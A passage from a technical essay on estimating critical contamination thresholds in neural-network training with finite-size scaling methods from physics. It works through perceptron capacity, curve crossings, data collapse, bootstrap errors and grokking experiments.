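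Halder and colleagues measured the damage under a fixed training schedule. Their figure is right for a developer who will keep the schedule fixed, but it may overstate the damage if the developer retunes it.

### Ranking data sets with small models

Developers already choose between data sets by using small training runs, called proxy runs, to predict the outcome of large ones. Wang, Wu and colleagues tested how well this works in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025). They compared 23 data recipes that differed in sources, quality filters and deduplication. The proxy models had 70 to 125 million parameters, and the larger target models had up to 1 billion. They tuned the target models separately for each recipe and used more than 20,000 training runs in total.

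Small changes in the learning rate could reverse which dataset did better. At one common learning rate, a 125-million-parameter proxy model did better when trained on DCLM, a web-text corpus, than on a version with stricter removal of duplicates, but at a slightly higher rate it did better on the stricter version.

Wang and colleagues compared the proxies' ranking with that of a larger tuned model using the Spearman rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation was below 0.75 at standard learning rates, but above 0.92 for all three families of proxy at rates below 0.0001. Between a 125-million-parameter GPT-2 and a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, the correlation rose above 0.95. They recommend learning rates of roughly 0.00001 to 0.000001, about 10 to 100 times lower than usual.

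A single training step suggests why this works. If g is the gradient of the validation loss and h the gradient of the training loss, a step with learning rate η changes the validation loss by about

−η g·h + ½η² hᵀHh,

where H is the curvature of the validation loss. At a very small η, only the first term matters. It measures how well the training data match the validation data, and that ranking tends to be similar in small and large models. At ordinary learning rates the second term can reverse the order.

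Models of different sizes may rank data mixtures in the same order and still have different contamination thresholds. Suppose that a small model fails at around 30% contamination and a large one at around 60%, and that the accuracy of both falls with every increase in ε. Both models then rank the mixtures from 10% to 90% in the same order, so the rank correlation is 1 even though one threshold is twice the other. Rank correlation ignores the heights and slopes of the accuracy curves, which finite-size scaling uses.

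Very small learning rates may even hide a threshold. For a mixture, h is (1 − ε) times the clean gradient plus ε times the gradient of the unwanted data, so the first-order term is linear in ε for any model size. An abrupt change would have to come from the higher-order terms or build up over many steps, and a tiny learning rate suppresses both.

Wang and colleagues also prove that small learning rates preserve rankings in wide random-feature models, which are networks in which only the last layer is trained. The proof assumes no label noise, so it does not cover the simplest kind of contamination. They cite a proof by Gu and colleagues that the best ratio of factual to web text can shift substantially between small and large models.

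### What one design would cost

The design below uses the ladder above with 20 tokens per parameter. It fits the threshold on the five sizes from 4 to 67 million parameters and holds out the two largest. Each dense set of contamination levels includes one clean control. The last column gives the compute as a multiple of the compute needed to train a billion-parameter model once.

| Stage | Sizes | Levels | Runs per size and level | Total runs | Compute |
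|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse tuning | 4 and 17 million | 10 | 256 | 5,120 | 0.66 |
| Coarse repeats | 4 and 17 million | 10 | 5 | 100 | 0.01 |
| Dense tuning | 4 to 67 million | 9 | 32 | 1,440 | 1.50 |
| Dense repeats | 4 to 67 million | 9 | 20 | 900 | 0.94 |
| Held-back sizes | 134 and 268 million | 5 | 8 for tuning, 10 repeats | 180 | 7.03 |
| Total | | | | 7,740 | 10.14 |

The dense tuning uses only 32 trials because the coarse sweep has already narrowed the search. If the best settings are at the edge of the narrowed range, the experimenter has to widen it.

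The total is about 1.4 × 10²¹ operations, or about 1,950 GPU-hours if each GPU sustains 2 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. The actual time would be longer because very small models use a GPU inefficiently. The 3,078 runs at 4 million parameters need less than 5% of the compute of one billion-parameter run, but at half an hour each, they would occupy a GPU for about 1,540 hours.

More than two thirds of the compute goes to the held-back sizes, which are needed to check the extrapolation. Lourie and colleagues found that formulas fitted to independent samples of small runs agreed near the data but diverged at larger sizes. They fitted their own formula on models of up to 34 million parameters, used models of 67 and 134 million to choose between methods, and kept those of 268 million for the final test. In the design above, the 134-million-parameter runs could similarly be used to decide whether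 to leave out the smallest models, but the 268-million-parameter runs should not be used for such choices.

### Checking the ladder with training curves

Qiu and colleagues provide a way to check whether a ladder is consistent. They trained networks with about 10 to 80 million parameters to predict pixels in images or moves in chess games. From each model's loss, they subtracted the estimated irreducible loss, which no increase in size or data could remove. They then divided the result by its final value and plotted it against the fraction of training completed. The curves for all sizes coincided.

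A common formula for the loss of a model with N parameters after D tokens explains why:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b,

where E is the irreducible loss. Compute is proportional to ND, so at a fixed budget a larger model gets fewer tokens. Setting the derivative of L to zero under this constraint gives the best balance,

a A/N^a = b B/D^b.

The data term of a compute-optimal model is therefore always a/b times its size term. After a fraction x of the training, the size term is unchanged and the data term is x^(−b) times its final value. Subtracting E and dividing by the final value gives

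ℓ(x) = (b + a x^(−b)) / (a + b).

N cancels, so every model size follows the same curve. For example, with a = b = 0.3, the avoidable loss halfway through training is 12% above its final value at every size. This derivation assumes a constant learning rate, but Qiu and colleagues found the same agreement when the rate fell during training, which they explain with their model of gradient noise.

Three mistakes break the collapse:

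- Increasing the data at the wrong rate changes the balance between the two terms from one size to the next. In the chess experiment, the best number of tokens grew as N^1.02. When Qiu and colleagues used N^1.2 instead, the curves separated.
- Subtracting the wrong irreducible loss leaves a constant in the numerator and denominator that does not cancel.
- Scaling the learning rate wrongly makes models of different sizes learn at different relative speeds. Replacing a rule that adjusts the rate to the network's width with a constant rate broke the collapse, even among small models whose final losses were almost identical.

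Qiu and colleagues judged the agreement by comparing the spread between normalised curves with the variation in loss between five seeds of the same model. When the learning rate decayed to zero, the spread was smaller than the variation between seeds for up to the last half of training. This is possible because a run with unusually low loss near the end of training tends to have low final loss too, so dividing each curve by its own final loss removes some of the variation between seeds.

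This collapse is a sign of good scaling and gives no evidence of a critical point. Its horizontal axis is training progress, not ε, and the formula behind it has no threshold. Contamination can even enter that formula without disturbing the collapse. In the law that Subramanyam and colleagues fitted, corrupting samples multiplies the data term by Q^(−γ), where Q is the share of intact samples. The normalised curve becomes

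(b + a Q^(−γ) x^(−b)) / (b + a Q^(−γ)),

which still does not depend on N. Models of every size would collapse at every contamination level, although the law contains no critical fraction above which learning suddenly fails.

*Scaling with Collapse* (Bergsma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) extended the result to practical language models, in which width, depth, batch size, learning rate and weight decay (a steady shrinking of the weights) all change with size. The curves collapsed when models of different sizes had the same number of tokens per parameter, the same learning-rate schedule, and the same fraction of training over which the optimiser effectively averages its updates. For the AdamW optimiser, this fraction is the batch size in tokens divided by the product of learning rate, weight decay and total tokens. Both this fraction and the number of tokens per parameter differ between the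 Llama-2 models, and their curves do not collapse.

Their model family, Celerity, has five sizes from 300 million to 3.9 billion parameters. The collapse was tight at 80 tokens per parameter and slightly looser early in training at 20, where the models spent different shares of training warming up the learning rate. They divided the loss by its final value without subtracting an irreducible loss, which gave the best agreement in their data. *Abra* (2026) reports a similar collapse in models that generate images, although only the three sizes up to 250 million parameters had enough seeds for a proper test.

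Checking whether the curves from different model sizes collapse is most useful on the clean runs, before the contamination sweeps begin. If the clean curves disagree, a shift in the threshold between sizes could come from the training recipe. A failure to collapse is harder to interpret in contaminated runs, because their curves might separate near a real threshold even under a good recipe.

The check can also catch faults before they show up in the final loss. In one Celerity run with 1.8 billion parameters, the normalised loss curve left the reference about 60% of the way through training, but the raw loss didn't visibly rise until after 90%. Bergsma and colleagues traced the fault to a numerical error that occurred only at certain per-device batch sizes. In a threshold experiment, a fault like this at one model size could shift the whole curve for that size.

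However, training loss alone can mislead. At 234 tokens per parameter, the curves of the larger Celerity models diverged late in training because their training loss fell disproportionately, while their loss on held-out text stayed in line with projections. Contaminated data makes this problem worse because a model can lower its training loss by learning the errors. The comparison across sizes should therefore include the loss on clean held-out text.

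## Estimating the critical fraction from the curves

The training runs produce one curve for each model size, plotting the order parameter against the contamination fraction ε. Physicists have four common ways to estimate the critical fraction ε_c and the exponent ν from such curves: find where the curves cross, measure how fast the transition narrows, follow a fixed success level as the size grows, or fit all the curves at once. Testing these methods on a problem with a known threshold shows how well each one works on small systems.

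### A threshold with an exact answer

A perceptron with N continuous weights receives P random inputs, each labelled +1 or −1 by coin toss. It can store this set if some choice of weights produces the assigned label for every input. The labels follow no rule, so the perceptron can only memorise them. The load P/N is the control variable, N is the size variable, and the share of random sets that the perceptron can store is the order parameter.

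Thomas Cover published the exact share in 1965:

2^(1−P) × [ C(P−1, 0) + C(P−1, 1) + … + C(P−1, N−1) ],

where C(P−1, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from P − 1. This is also the probability of at most N − 1 heads in P − 1 fair coin tosses. When P = 2N, the number of tosses is odd, and heads are in the minority exactly half of the time. The share is therefore 0.5 at a load of 2, whatever N is.

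| Load P/N | N = 5 | N = 10 | N = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 0.773 | 0.849 | 0.925 |
| 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2.4 | 0.274 | 0.202 | 0.121 |

Larger perceptrons store a greater share below a load of 2 and a smaller share above it. In an infinite perceptron, the share drops from 1 to 0 at exactly 2. Nadler and Fink (1996), in *Finite size scaling in neural networks*, used this case to show that finite-size scaling works for a neural network. For large N the share approaches

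Φ( (2N − P)/√P ),

so near the threshold it depends only on (P/N − 2)√N, and ν = 2.

### Where the curves cross

The crossing method has four steps.

1. Pair each size with one that is larger by a fixed factor, such as N with 2N.
2. Fit a smooth curve to the points near the crossing for each size, and solve for the value of ε at which the two curves meet.
3. Plot these crossings against a decreasing function of size, and extrapolate to infinite size.
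4. Compare the slopes of the two curves where they cross. The scaling form makes the slope grow as N^(1/ν), so for sizes N and 2N, 1/ν is the logarithm of the ratio of slopes divided by ln 2.

The perceptron curves all cross at exactly P/N = 2. Between P = 2N − 1 and P = 2N + 1, they fall with slopes of 0.649, 0.904 and 1.270 for N = 5, 10 and 20. The slopes for N = 5 and 10 give ν = 2.09, and those for N = 10 and 20 give ν = 2.04, so even small perceptrons come close to the true value of 2.

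The crossings usually drift, because small systems depart from the simple scaling formula. Physicists call these departures corrections to scaling, and they fade as systems grow. Suppose that near the threshold the order parameter is

A + B(ε − ε_c)N^(1/ν) + C N^(−ω),

where the last term is the correction. Setting this equal for N and 2N puts the crossing at a distance from ε_c proportional to N^(−(1/ν + ω)). The crossing therefore approaches ε_c faster than the transition narrows, which makes it a good estimator for small systems.

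*Duality between the deconfined quantum-critical point and the bosonic topological transition* (2017) applies the method to simulated quantum magnets with up to 44 sites on a side. The crossings extrapolate to 0.6197 ± 0.0002, with a fitted value of 4.0 ± 0.2 for 1/ν + ω. The slopes give ν = 0.48 and the heights of the crossings give ω = 2.3, so 1/ν + ω is about 4.4 by this route. The rough agreement between the two values is a useful check because they come from different features of the curves.

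The ratio between the two sizes in each pair should stay the same, because how far the crossing drifts depends on it. *When Does Triadic Balance Reduce to Pairwise Order?* (2026) uses pairs from 64 and 128 up to 1,024 and 2,048 in a model with a known threshold of 0.125. A straight-line fit of the crossings against 1/N gives an estimate of 0.12498. The fit leaves out pairs with other ratios, partly because crossings that share a size are not independent. But neighbouring pairs in the chosen sequence also share a size, so the errors in their crossings are still related.

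The share of runs that succeed has β = 0, so its curves for different sizes can cross at one point without rescaling. For an order parameter m that vanishes gradually at the threshold, physicists often use the Binder cumulant, which is based on the ratio of the average of m⁴ to the square of the average of m². In the scaling form, both parts of this ratio contain the factor N^(−4β/ν), which cancels, so the cumulant's curves can also cross at one point. In a training experiment, the averages would be taken over seeds, and the method would need more seeds than an ordinary average does because fourth powers give a lot of weight to a few extreme runs.

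### How fast the transition narrows

The width of the transition, such as the distance in ε between the 0.9 and 0.1 levels, gives ν without an estimate of ε_c. The slope of the logarithm of this width against log N is −1/ν.

The table applies this to the perceptron, using loads from the normal approximation above. The last column gives the load at which the exact curve is steepest.

| N | Load at 90% stored | Load at 10% stored | Width | Steepest point |
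|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.337 | 2.991 | 1.654 | 1.800 |
| 20 | 1.634 | 2.448 | 0.815 | 1.950 |
| 80 | 1.807 | 2.213 | 0.406 | 1.988 |

Each fourfold increase in N roughly halves the width. The first two sizes give ν = 1.96 and the last two give 1.99.

In *Percolation and Criticality in Hyperuniform Networks*, Wang, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied when random links between points form a cluster that spans the whole system. They first measured the width between the 85% and 15% levels to get ν. They then plotted the steepest point of each curve against the width and extrapolated to zero width. Finally, they held ν fixed and adjusted the threshold until the curves collapsed as closely as possible.

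Their results also show how corrections to scaling can bias a width. In networks built from completely random points, the widths gave ν = 1.373 ± 0.008, almost five standard errors above the 4/3 they expected for this kind of transition. When they included a correction that shrinks as the networks get larger, the data agreed with 4/3. The quoted error covered random variation in the simulations but not the error from using too simple a formula.

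Extrapolating to zero width assumes that the location of the transition shifts in proportion to its width. Korutcheva and Tonchev (2000), in *Finite Size Scaling of Perceptron*, found that this is false for the perceptron. The distance between the steepest point and 2 shrinks as 1/N, while the width shrinks as N^(−1/2). In the exact formula, the curve is steepest around P = 2N − 1, which is a load of 2 − 1/N. Plotting the steepest points for N = 20 and 80 against the width gives a threshold of 2.02, and plotting them against 1/N gives exactly 2. The error is small here, but the right exponent for an extrapolation depends on which feature of the curve the experimenter follows.

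### Following a fixed success level

Another method is to find the value of ε at which, say, 90% of runs succeed, and to follow it as the models grow. The scaling form puts this value at

ε_90(N) = ε_c + x_90 N^(−1/ν),

where x_90 is the point at which the scaling function equals 0.9. Plotting ε_90 against N^(−1/ν) should therefore give a straight line that reaches ε_c at infinite size.

This is probably the most natural method for a developer, who cares about a particular success rate, but its estimate depends heavily on ν. For the perceptron, the 90% loads at N = 20 and N = 80 are 1.634 and 1.807. Extrapolating them in N^(−1/2), the correct power, gives 2 × 1.807 − 1.634 = 1.98. Extrapolating in 1/N gives (4 × 1.807 − 1.634)/3 = 1.86. Both lines pass through both points, so we cannot tell from the fit which one is wrong.

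Comparing two success levels can test the choice of exponent, because an infinite system has only one threshold and both levels should extrapolate to it. With N^(−1/2), the loads at 10% success extrapolate to 1.98, in agreement with the loads at 90% success. With 1/N, the 10% loads extrapolate to 2.13 and the 90% loads to 1.86. A gap this large suggests that the exponent is wrong or that the systems are too small.

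Fitting the exponent only partly solves the problem. A curve with a free exponent through the 90% loads at all three sizes gives a threshold of 2.05 and implies ν = 2.6. Much of this error comes from the smallest perceptron. The normal approximation is also slightly off for N = 5, where the exact formula gives a load of 1.38 instead of 1.34, and using exact loads moves the extrapolated threshold to about 2.1. Estimating ν from the widths or slopes and then using that value in the extrapolation is safer.

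The 50% level barely moves for this perceptron because its curves happen to cross at 0.5. Researchers often assume the same of other systems, but their curves may cross at 0.7 or 0.1, and the 50% level then drifts with system size.

### Fitting all the curves at once

The last method adjusts ε_c and ν until the curves from all sizes collapse onto one. Judging the result by eye is unreliable, so physicists minimise a measure of the remaining disagreement. Houdayer and Hartmann (2004), in *Low-temperature behavior of two-dimensional Gaussian Ising spin glasses*, defined one that Melchert later built into the autoScale program:

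S = (1/n) Σ (y_i − Y_i)² / (dy_i² + dY_i²).

Here y_i is a measured point after rescaling, Y_i is the height of the common curve at the same place, dy_i and dY_i are their standard errors, and n is the number of points in the sum.

1. Choose trial values of ε_c and ν, and of β/ν if β is not zero.
2. Move each measurement to the horizontal position x = (ε − ε_c)N^(1/ν), and multiply its height and standard error by N^(β/ν).
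3. For each point, find the two neighbouring points on either side of it in every other size's data. Fit a straight line through all of these neighbours, weighting the more precise ones more heavily. The line's height at x is Y_i. Leave the point out if no other size has data on both sides of it.
4. Compute S, change the trial values, and repeat until S stops falling.
5. Start again from different trial values, because the search can get stuck in a poor local minimum.

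If the curves really coincide, S should be about 1, because points typically miss the common curve by about one standard error.

The perceptron shows how a wrong threshold increases S. Suppose an experimenter estimates each share from 1,000 random sets. With the correct threshold of 2 and ν = 2, a load of 1.8 at N = 20 and a load of 1.9 at N = 80 have the same x. Their exact shares are 0.750 and 0.742, and the difference adds only 0.16 to the sum in S. With a trial threshold of 1.9, the points for N = 20 and N = 80 at a load of 1.9 both have x = 0. Their exact shares are 0.629 and 0.742, and the difference adds about 30. Sampling noise adds about 1 more in either case.

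The smallest systems can bias the estimated threshold here too. At N = 5, the matching load is 1.6 and the share is 0.773, which adds 2.6 to the mismatch when compared with N = 80, even though both trial values are correct. Moving the threshold away from 2 can reduce this mismatch. Collecting more data does not help, because smaller standard errors give the same difference more weight. The experimenter has to leave out the smallest sizes, add a correction term, or use only points near the threshold.

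Houdayer and Hartmann's own data show how much the estimate of 1/ν can depend on which points are used. They simulated spin glasses (magnets with random interactions) on grids with 10 to 75 sites on a side. No value of ν made all the data collapse. The larger grids and the points closest to the transition gave 1/ν = 0.295 ± 0.03, with S = 1.28. Points further away gave 1/ν ≈ 0.38, but with S = 6.6, which indicates a poor fit. Houdayer and Hartmann suggest that such data explain some of the higher values of 1/ν in earlier papers.

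Melchert recommends repeating the fit over windows of different widths in x. Narrower windows usually lower S but leave fewer points to fit. In his grid example, the best collapse used only points with x between −1 and 1, and gave S = 0.74 and 1/ν = 0.748 ± 0.007, compared with the exact value of 0.75. He sets the error bars by changing a parameter until S rises by 1. Because S is an average over points, this gives wider error bars than the usual rule, in which the total rises by 1.

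The older measure in *A Measure of data-collapse for scaling* uses each curve in turn as the reference and averages the distances of the others from it. It does not divide these distances by the measurement errors, so there is no standard value, such as 1, to compare its minimum against. It can be used to rank trial values, but not to test whether the remaining disagreement is larger than chance would produce.

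The bootstrap is the most direct way to get error bars for training runs. At each size and contamination level, the experimenter resamples the existing seeds with replacement, then repeats the whole fit, including the interpolation and any extrapolation, so that correlated errors carry through to the result. After about a thousand rounds, the standard deviation of the fitted thresholds is the error of ε_c. It is also useful to plot the fitted pairs of ε_c and ν, because a change in one can partly compensate for a change in the other.

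With only five seeds, the bootstrap underestimates the standard error of an average by about 11%. It also estimates an error of zero when all 20 runs at some level succeed, because resampling them always gives 20 successes, and that point can then dominate S. Adding half a success and half a failure to every count before computing the errors prevents these zero estimates.

### A small error bar around a doubtful answer

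Nadler and Fink used the joint fit on binary perceptrons, whose weights are all +1 or −1. N such weights have only 2^N settings, while P inputs can be labelled in 2^P ways, so the critical load cannot be above 1. They tried every setting of the weights for networks with up to 30 inputs, to avoid depending on a training algorithm. They tested about 1,000 random sets for each point and fitted the critical load and ν together in each of about 1,000 bootstrap samples.

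They also studied networks with several hidden units, each connected to its own share of the inputs. A committee machine outputs the majority vote of its hidden units, and a parity machine outputs the product of their signs.

| Network | Hidden units | Critical load | ν | Share stored at the critical load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single perceptron | – | 0.796 ± 0.010 | 1.68 ± 0.09 | 0.70 |
| Committee machine | 3 | 0.899 ± 0.008 | 1.28 ± 0.06 | 0.49 |
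| Committee machine | 5 | 0.932 ± 0.012 | 1.15 ± 0.08 | 0.36 |
| Parity machine | 2 | 0.992 ± 0.005 | 1.02 ± 0.04 | 0.37 |
| Parity machine | 5 | 0.983 ± 0.009 | 0.91 ± 0.04 | 0.07 |

The exponent ν and the height of the crossing vary widely among these networks, although all of them have binary weights and perform the same task. Using ν from one network to extrapolate the 50% level of another could give the wrong threshold. Nadler and Fink suggest that extrapolating in 1/N caused some of the problems in earlier simulations.

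Nadler and Fink's result for the single perceptron conflicts with an analytical calculation by Krauth and Mézard, which gives 0.833. The gap is almost four times the bootstrap error, and Nadler and Fink took it as evidence against the calculation. In *Comment on "Finite Size Scaling in Neural Networks"*, Schröder and Urbanczik (1997) argued instead that Nadler and Fink's networks were too small. They used a faster search that discards groups of weight settings at once, which let them study larger networks with at least 30,000 trials per point.

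Their main argument is a test that needs no fit. Under the scaling form, the stored share at a fixed load can either rise or fall with N, but not both. At a load of 0.8, the share changed direction as N grew, so the scaling form does not describe networks this small. At 0.810, the share was 0.6660 ± 0.0007 for N = 21 and 0.6696 ± 0.0020 for N = 42. A rising share would put the threshold above 0.810, but this increase is less than two standard errors. The change of direction at 0.8 is better evidence that the first estimate was unreliable.

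The bootstrap could not have revealed this problem, because it measures how much the answer would vary if someone repeated the experiment with networks of the same sizes, and every repetition would have the same bias. In a contamination experiment, the same test requires only a plot of the order parameter against model size at each value of ε. If the curve for some ε rises and then falls by more than the variation between seeds would account for, the smallest models should not be in the fit.

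### Estimates from trained networks

Applying these methods to trained networks is harder, because each run takes a lot of compute and the range of sizes is often small. In *Pruning-induced phases in fully-connected neural networks*, Pan, Aggarwal and Pixley (2026) trained networks to recognise handwritten digits, then switched off a fraction of the neurons, chosen at random, during testing. This fraction was the control variable, the loss on test images was the order parameter, and the number of training images, from 10,000 to 60,000, was the size variable. Each point is an average over 20 training runs, with 100 random choices of neurons per run.

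In one set of networks, the curves clearly crossed when about 60% of the neurons were off. Training on more images lowered the loss when fewer neurons were off and raised it when more were off. The joint fit put the threshold at 0.60 ± 0.02, but the scaling formula did not describe the data to within their errors. The fit's measure of disagreement, which is similar to S, was 26.6 at best, so a typical point missed the common curve by about five standard errors.

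The data also barely distinguish between two formulas. Pan and colleagues prefer one that replaces N^(1/ν) with (ln N)^(1/σ), where σ is about 0.8, so the transition narrows extremely slowly. The ordinary form, with ν of 8 or more, also produced a collapse, though a slightly worse one on average. Under both formulas, the transition narrows by about 20% from 10,000 to 60,000 images. Halving the width from there would require 15 million images under the ordinary form with ν = 8, and about 210 million under the logarithmic one.

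A gradual change could produce much the same collapse. Pan and colleagues found that the loss is proportional to a power of N, with an exponent that changes from negative to positive as more neurons are switched off. If the exponent passes smoothly through zero at p_c, the loss near that point depends mainly on (p − p_c) ln N, where p is the share of neurons that are off. This is their formula with σ = 1, and their fitted values of σ ranged from about 0.8 to 1.0. The collapse therefore adds little to the simpler finding that extra data help on one side of p_c and hurt on the other.

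Bi, Zhang and colleagues (*Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, 2026) also found a common crossing, in small networks learning modular arithmetic, but they considered the exponents from a data collapse too unreliable to report.

Seidler and Abel measured a common threshold and a shrinking width in image classifiers. They started with eight published EfficientNet models, with 5.3 to 66 million parameters, that were already trained to classify ImageNet photographs. They added noise to test images in up to 5,000 steps, following a procedure from image-generating diffusion models. Each step t scales down the pixel values slightly and adds random noise with variance 0.0001 + 0.000004t.

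The accuracy of all eight models fell sharply between about steps 1,000 and 2,000. The larger models were more accurate, and their accuracy fell more steeply. Seidler and Abel report a single critical value for all eight models at step 1,845.934, but elsewhere in the paper they put it at about 2,000. They give no error bar to justify the three decimal places.

This common value may also reflect the images more than the networks. In the standard version of the procedure, the image at step 1,846 is the original multiplied by about 0.03, plus noise with a standard deviation of almost 1. Seidler and Abel write that the images in this range contain too little information for classification. Once no model can do better than guessing, all the accuracy curves meet at the same low level, whether or not there is a threshold. A crossing like the perceptron's would require larger models to do worse than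 smaller ones beyond the critical step.

Seidler and Abel call the eight models' 12-fold range of sizes inadequate for a scaling study, so they trained smaller networks of the same type on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. The smallest has about 10,000 parameters. In these networks, the transition width shrank as N^(−0.27). Seidler and Abel measured the width between pairs of accuracy levels equally far from 0.5, such as 0.1 and 0.9 or 0.2 and 0.8, and every pair gave that exponent.

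Over Seidler and Abel's thousandfold range of sizes, this reduces the width to about 15% of its starting value. They round the exponent to 0.3, which would make it about 13%. The agreement between different pairs of levels is good evidence that the transition narrows steadily, as expected under the scaling form.

The exact exponent is less certain. The smallest networks have very poor accuracy even on clean images, so they cannot reach a level of 0.9 unless their accuracy is rescaled, and Seidler and Abel do not explain how they handled this. The exponent could also depend on the unit of noise. Between steps 1,000 and 2,000, the strength of the original image falls from about 35% to 2%, so a wide transition could have quite a different relative width in image strength than in steps.

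Most importantly, Seidler and Abel added noise only to test images, not to training data. A network that trains on noisy images might learn to ignore the noise or fail to learn the classes at all, and neither can happen in their experiment. Their threshold therefore cannot be used to estimate ε_c, and an exponent of 0.27 for noisy inputs gives no reason to expect the same exponent for contaminated training data.

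## Testing whether the threshold is real

A system with no threshold can still produce a steep curve and a good data collapse. One example is the learner that takes a majority vote over the first 100 copies of a fact and ignores the rest. In training sets of up to 100 copies, it behaves exactly like a learner that counts every copy. The table gives the range of flip rates over which each learner's error rises from 0.1 to 0.9.

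| Copies in the training set | Counts every copy | Counts only the first 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.248 | 0.248 |
| 50 | 0.178 | 0.178 |
| 100 | 0.127 | 0.127 |
| 200 | 0.090 | 0.127 |
| 400 | 0.064 | 0.127 |

Up to 100 copies, the curves for both learners sharpen, cross at one point and collapse with ν = 2, so no analysis of those sizes could show that one learner has only a crossover. Tests for a threshold are therefore most useful when they include sizes large enough for a crossover to look different from a threshold.

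### Five tests and how each can fail

1. **Sharpening.** The transition should keep narrowing as size grows. The test fails if the width levels off, as it does above for the learner that counts only 100 copies.
2. **A shared crossing.** Curves from different sizes should cross near one value of ε. The test fails if they do not cross, or if the crossings spread apart as size grows.
3. **No systematic drift.** Any movement of the crossings should shrink quickly with size. The test fails if they keep moving by similar amounts.
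4. **Growing fluctuations.** The variance between runs, multiplied by system size, should have a peak near the threshold, and the peak should grow as a power of size. The test fails if the peak levels off.
5. **Prediction.** A fit to the smaller sizes should predict the curves of larger ones that the experimenter left out. The test fails if the new curves miss the prediction, or if a formula without a threshold predicts them just as well.

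Curves that get steeper as models grow are weak evidence of a threshold on their own, partly because strict scoring can make every curve steeper. Crossings between the curves for different model sizes are better evidence, but some published crossings in other systems have not held up. *Information-Driven Phase Transition on Weighted Graphs with Spontaneous Dimensional Sensitivity* (2026) reports crossings that spread apart in larger systems, and concludes that the apparent order exists only in small ones.

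Some drift in the crossing is normal even when the threshold is real. For the standard two-dimensional model of a magnet, *Quantum criticality with two length scales* (2016) gives ν = 1 and a leading correction with exponent ω = 7/4, so the distance between the crossing and the threshold shrinks by a factor of 2^2.75, or almost seven, each time the size doubles.

The fluctuation test relies on how a system's N parts vary together. Far from a threshold, they vary almost independently, so the variance of their average falls as 1/N, and N times the variance, which physicists call the susceptibility, stays constant. Near a threshold, large groups of parts change together, and the susceptibility grows. At a crossover, the groups have a limited size, so the susceptibility stops growing once the system is much larger than the groups.

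Particle physicists used this test to settle whether ordinary matter has a true phase transition at very high temperature, where protons and neutrons dissolve into quarks. Aoki, Endrődi and colleagues (2006), in *The order of the quantum chromodynamics transition predicted by the standard model*, simulated volumes that differed by a factor of eight. A discontinuous transition would have made the peak in susceptibility eight times higher in the largest volume than in the smallest, and a continuous one would also have raised it substantially. The peak height did not change. They then extrapolated the inverse of the peak height to infinite volume, where a true transition would give zero. They got 22 ± 2 and concluded that the change is a crossover.

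*Lattice QCD* (2014) shows that the same test gives the opposite answer for a simpler theory without quarks, where the peak grows in proportion to volume. A peak that grows only a little does not pass the test. In *The QCD phase diagram for three-flavor Möbius domain-wall fermions* (2026), the peak rose less than either kind of transition would require and approached a limit exponentially, which most likely indicates a crossover.

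The fluctuation test does not work if each run is scored only as a success or a failure. The variance of that score is 0.25 wherever half of the runs succeed, regardless of model size and whether or not there is a threshold. The test needs a continuous order parameter that averages over many parts, such as the share of separate facts that a model gets right.

### Delayed generalisation in modular addition

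Bi and colleagues give the fullest example of these tests on trained networks. They studied "grokking", in which a network memorises its training examples early but learns to answer new ones correctly only much later. The task was to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by a prime p. With p = 113, there are 113² = 12,769 possible questions.

The control variable f is the share of all questions that the network trains on. All the training answers are correct, so f is not a contamination fraction, and its critical value can't be used to estimate ε_c. An experiment on contamination could keep f fixed and vary the share of training answers that are wrong.

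They used p as the size variable. Increasing p gives a larger task of the same kind, while the network stays fixed at two layers and a width of 128. They warn that the network's limited capacity could start to matter at much larger p.

To compute the order parameter, m, they recorded the network's internal activity on questions outside the training set and found the five directions in which it varies most. The parameter is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the variance along those five directions to the variance along all the others. It is 0 if the five directions hold half of the variance, 2.2 if they hold 90% and 4.6 if they hold 99%. It rises as the network replaces diffuse activity with a few regular patterns.

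The main sweep covered 13 primes from 53 to 251 and 10 training fractions from 0.15 to 0.8, with 50 seeds for each combination, for a total of 6,500 runs. A later, denser sweep of 3,300 runs covered six primes from 149 to 397 and 11 fractions from 0.36 to 0.46. In the main sweep, the rise in m became visibly steeper as p increased, so the experiment passed the sharpening test.

#### Crossings of the Binder cumulant

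To look for a shared crossing, Bi and colleagues used a version of the Binder cumulant,

U = 1 − ⟨m⁴⟩ / (3⟨m²⟩²),

where the angle brackets mean an average over seeds. In a magnet, m is the magnetisation, which is equally likely to be positive or negative. On the disordered side it has a normal distribution around zero, for which ⟨m⁴⟩ = 3⟨m²⟩², so U is 0. On the ordered side it is close to either +M or −M, and U is ⅔. Larger magnets get closer to both limits, so their curves are steeper and cross those of smaller magnets near the threshold.

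The order parameter for grokking lacks this symmetry. If all the runs give nearly the same nonzero value, U is close to ⅔, whether or not the network has generalised. For a small relative spread c (the standard deviation divided by the mean), U is about ⅔ − (4/3)c². The curves can therefore dip in the middle and cross more than once. When there were multiple crossings, Bi and colleagues kept only those on what they call the dominant branch.

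| Result | Main sweep | Denser sweep |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated critical f | 0.390 | 0.418 |
| Spread of the crossings | 0.057 | 0.019 |
| Drift with size | Not significant | Not significant |
| AIC difference in favour of growing fluctuations | 11.4 | 16.8 |
| Lowest U, extrapolated to infinite p | 0.001 ± 0.157 | −0.67 ± 0.11 |

The crossings passed the test within each sweep, but the estimate changed by 0.028 between sweeps, more than the 0.019 spread of the crossings in the denser sweep. The spread is therefore an unreliable measure of the error in the threshold. The estimate also depends on which crossings are included. For addition in the original sweep, it is 0.390 with the selected crossings, but an appendix gives 0.411 without that selection.

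The coarse grid may explain the shift, because the main sweep tested no fractions between 0.35 and 0.40 or between 0.40 and 0.50. Alternatively, the threshold may rise with p. Four primes appear in both sweeps, so comparing their crossings would help separate these explanations.

A third explanation is the limit of 40,000 training steps. With 512 examples per step and f = 0.42, that is about 2,200 passes through the training set for p = 149 but only about 310 for p = 397. Grokking takes a long time, so some of the larger networks may have failed because training ended too early.

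The lack of significant drift also does not rule out a slow drift. If the threshold fell as p^(−0.05), it would drop from 0.42 to 0.40 across the denser sweep, a change about as large as the spread of the crossings. It would be 0.27 at p = 1,000,000 and would approach zero as p grew further.

#### Growth or levelling off

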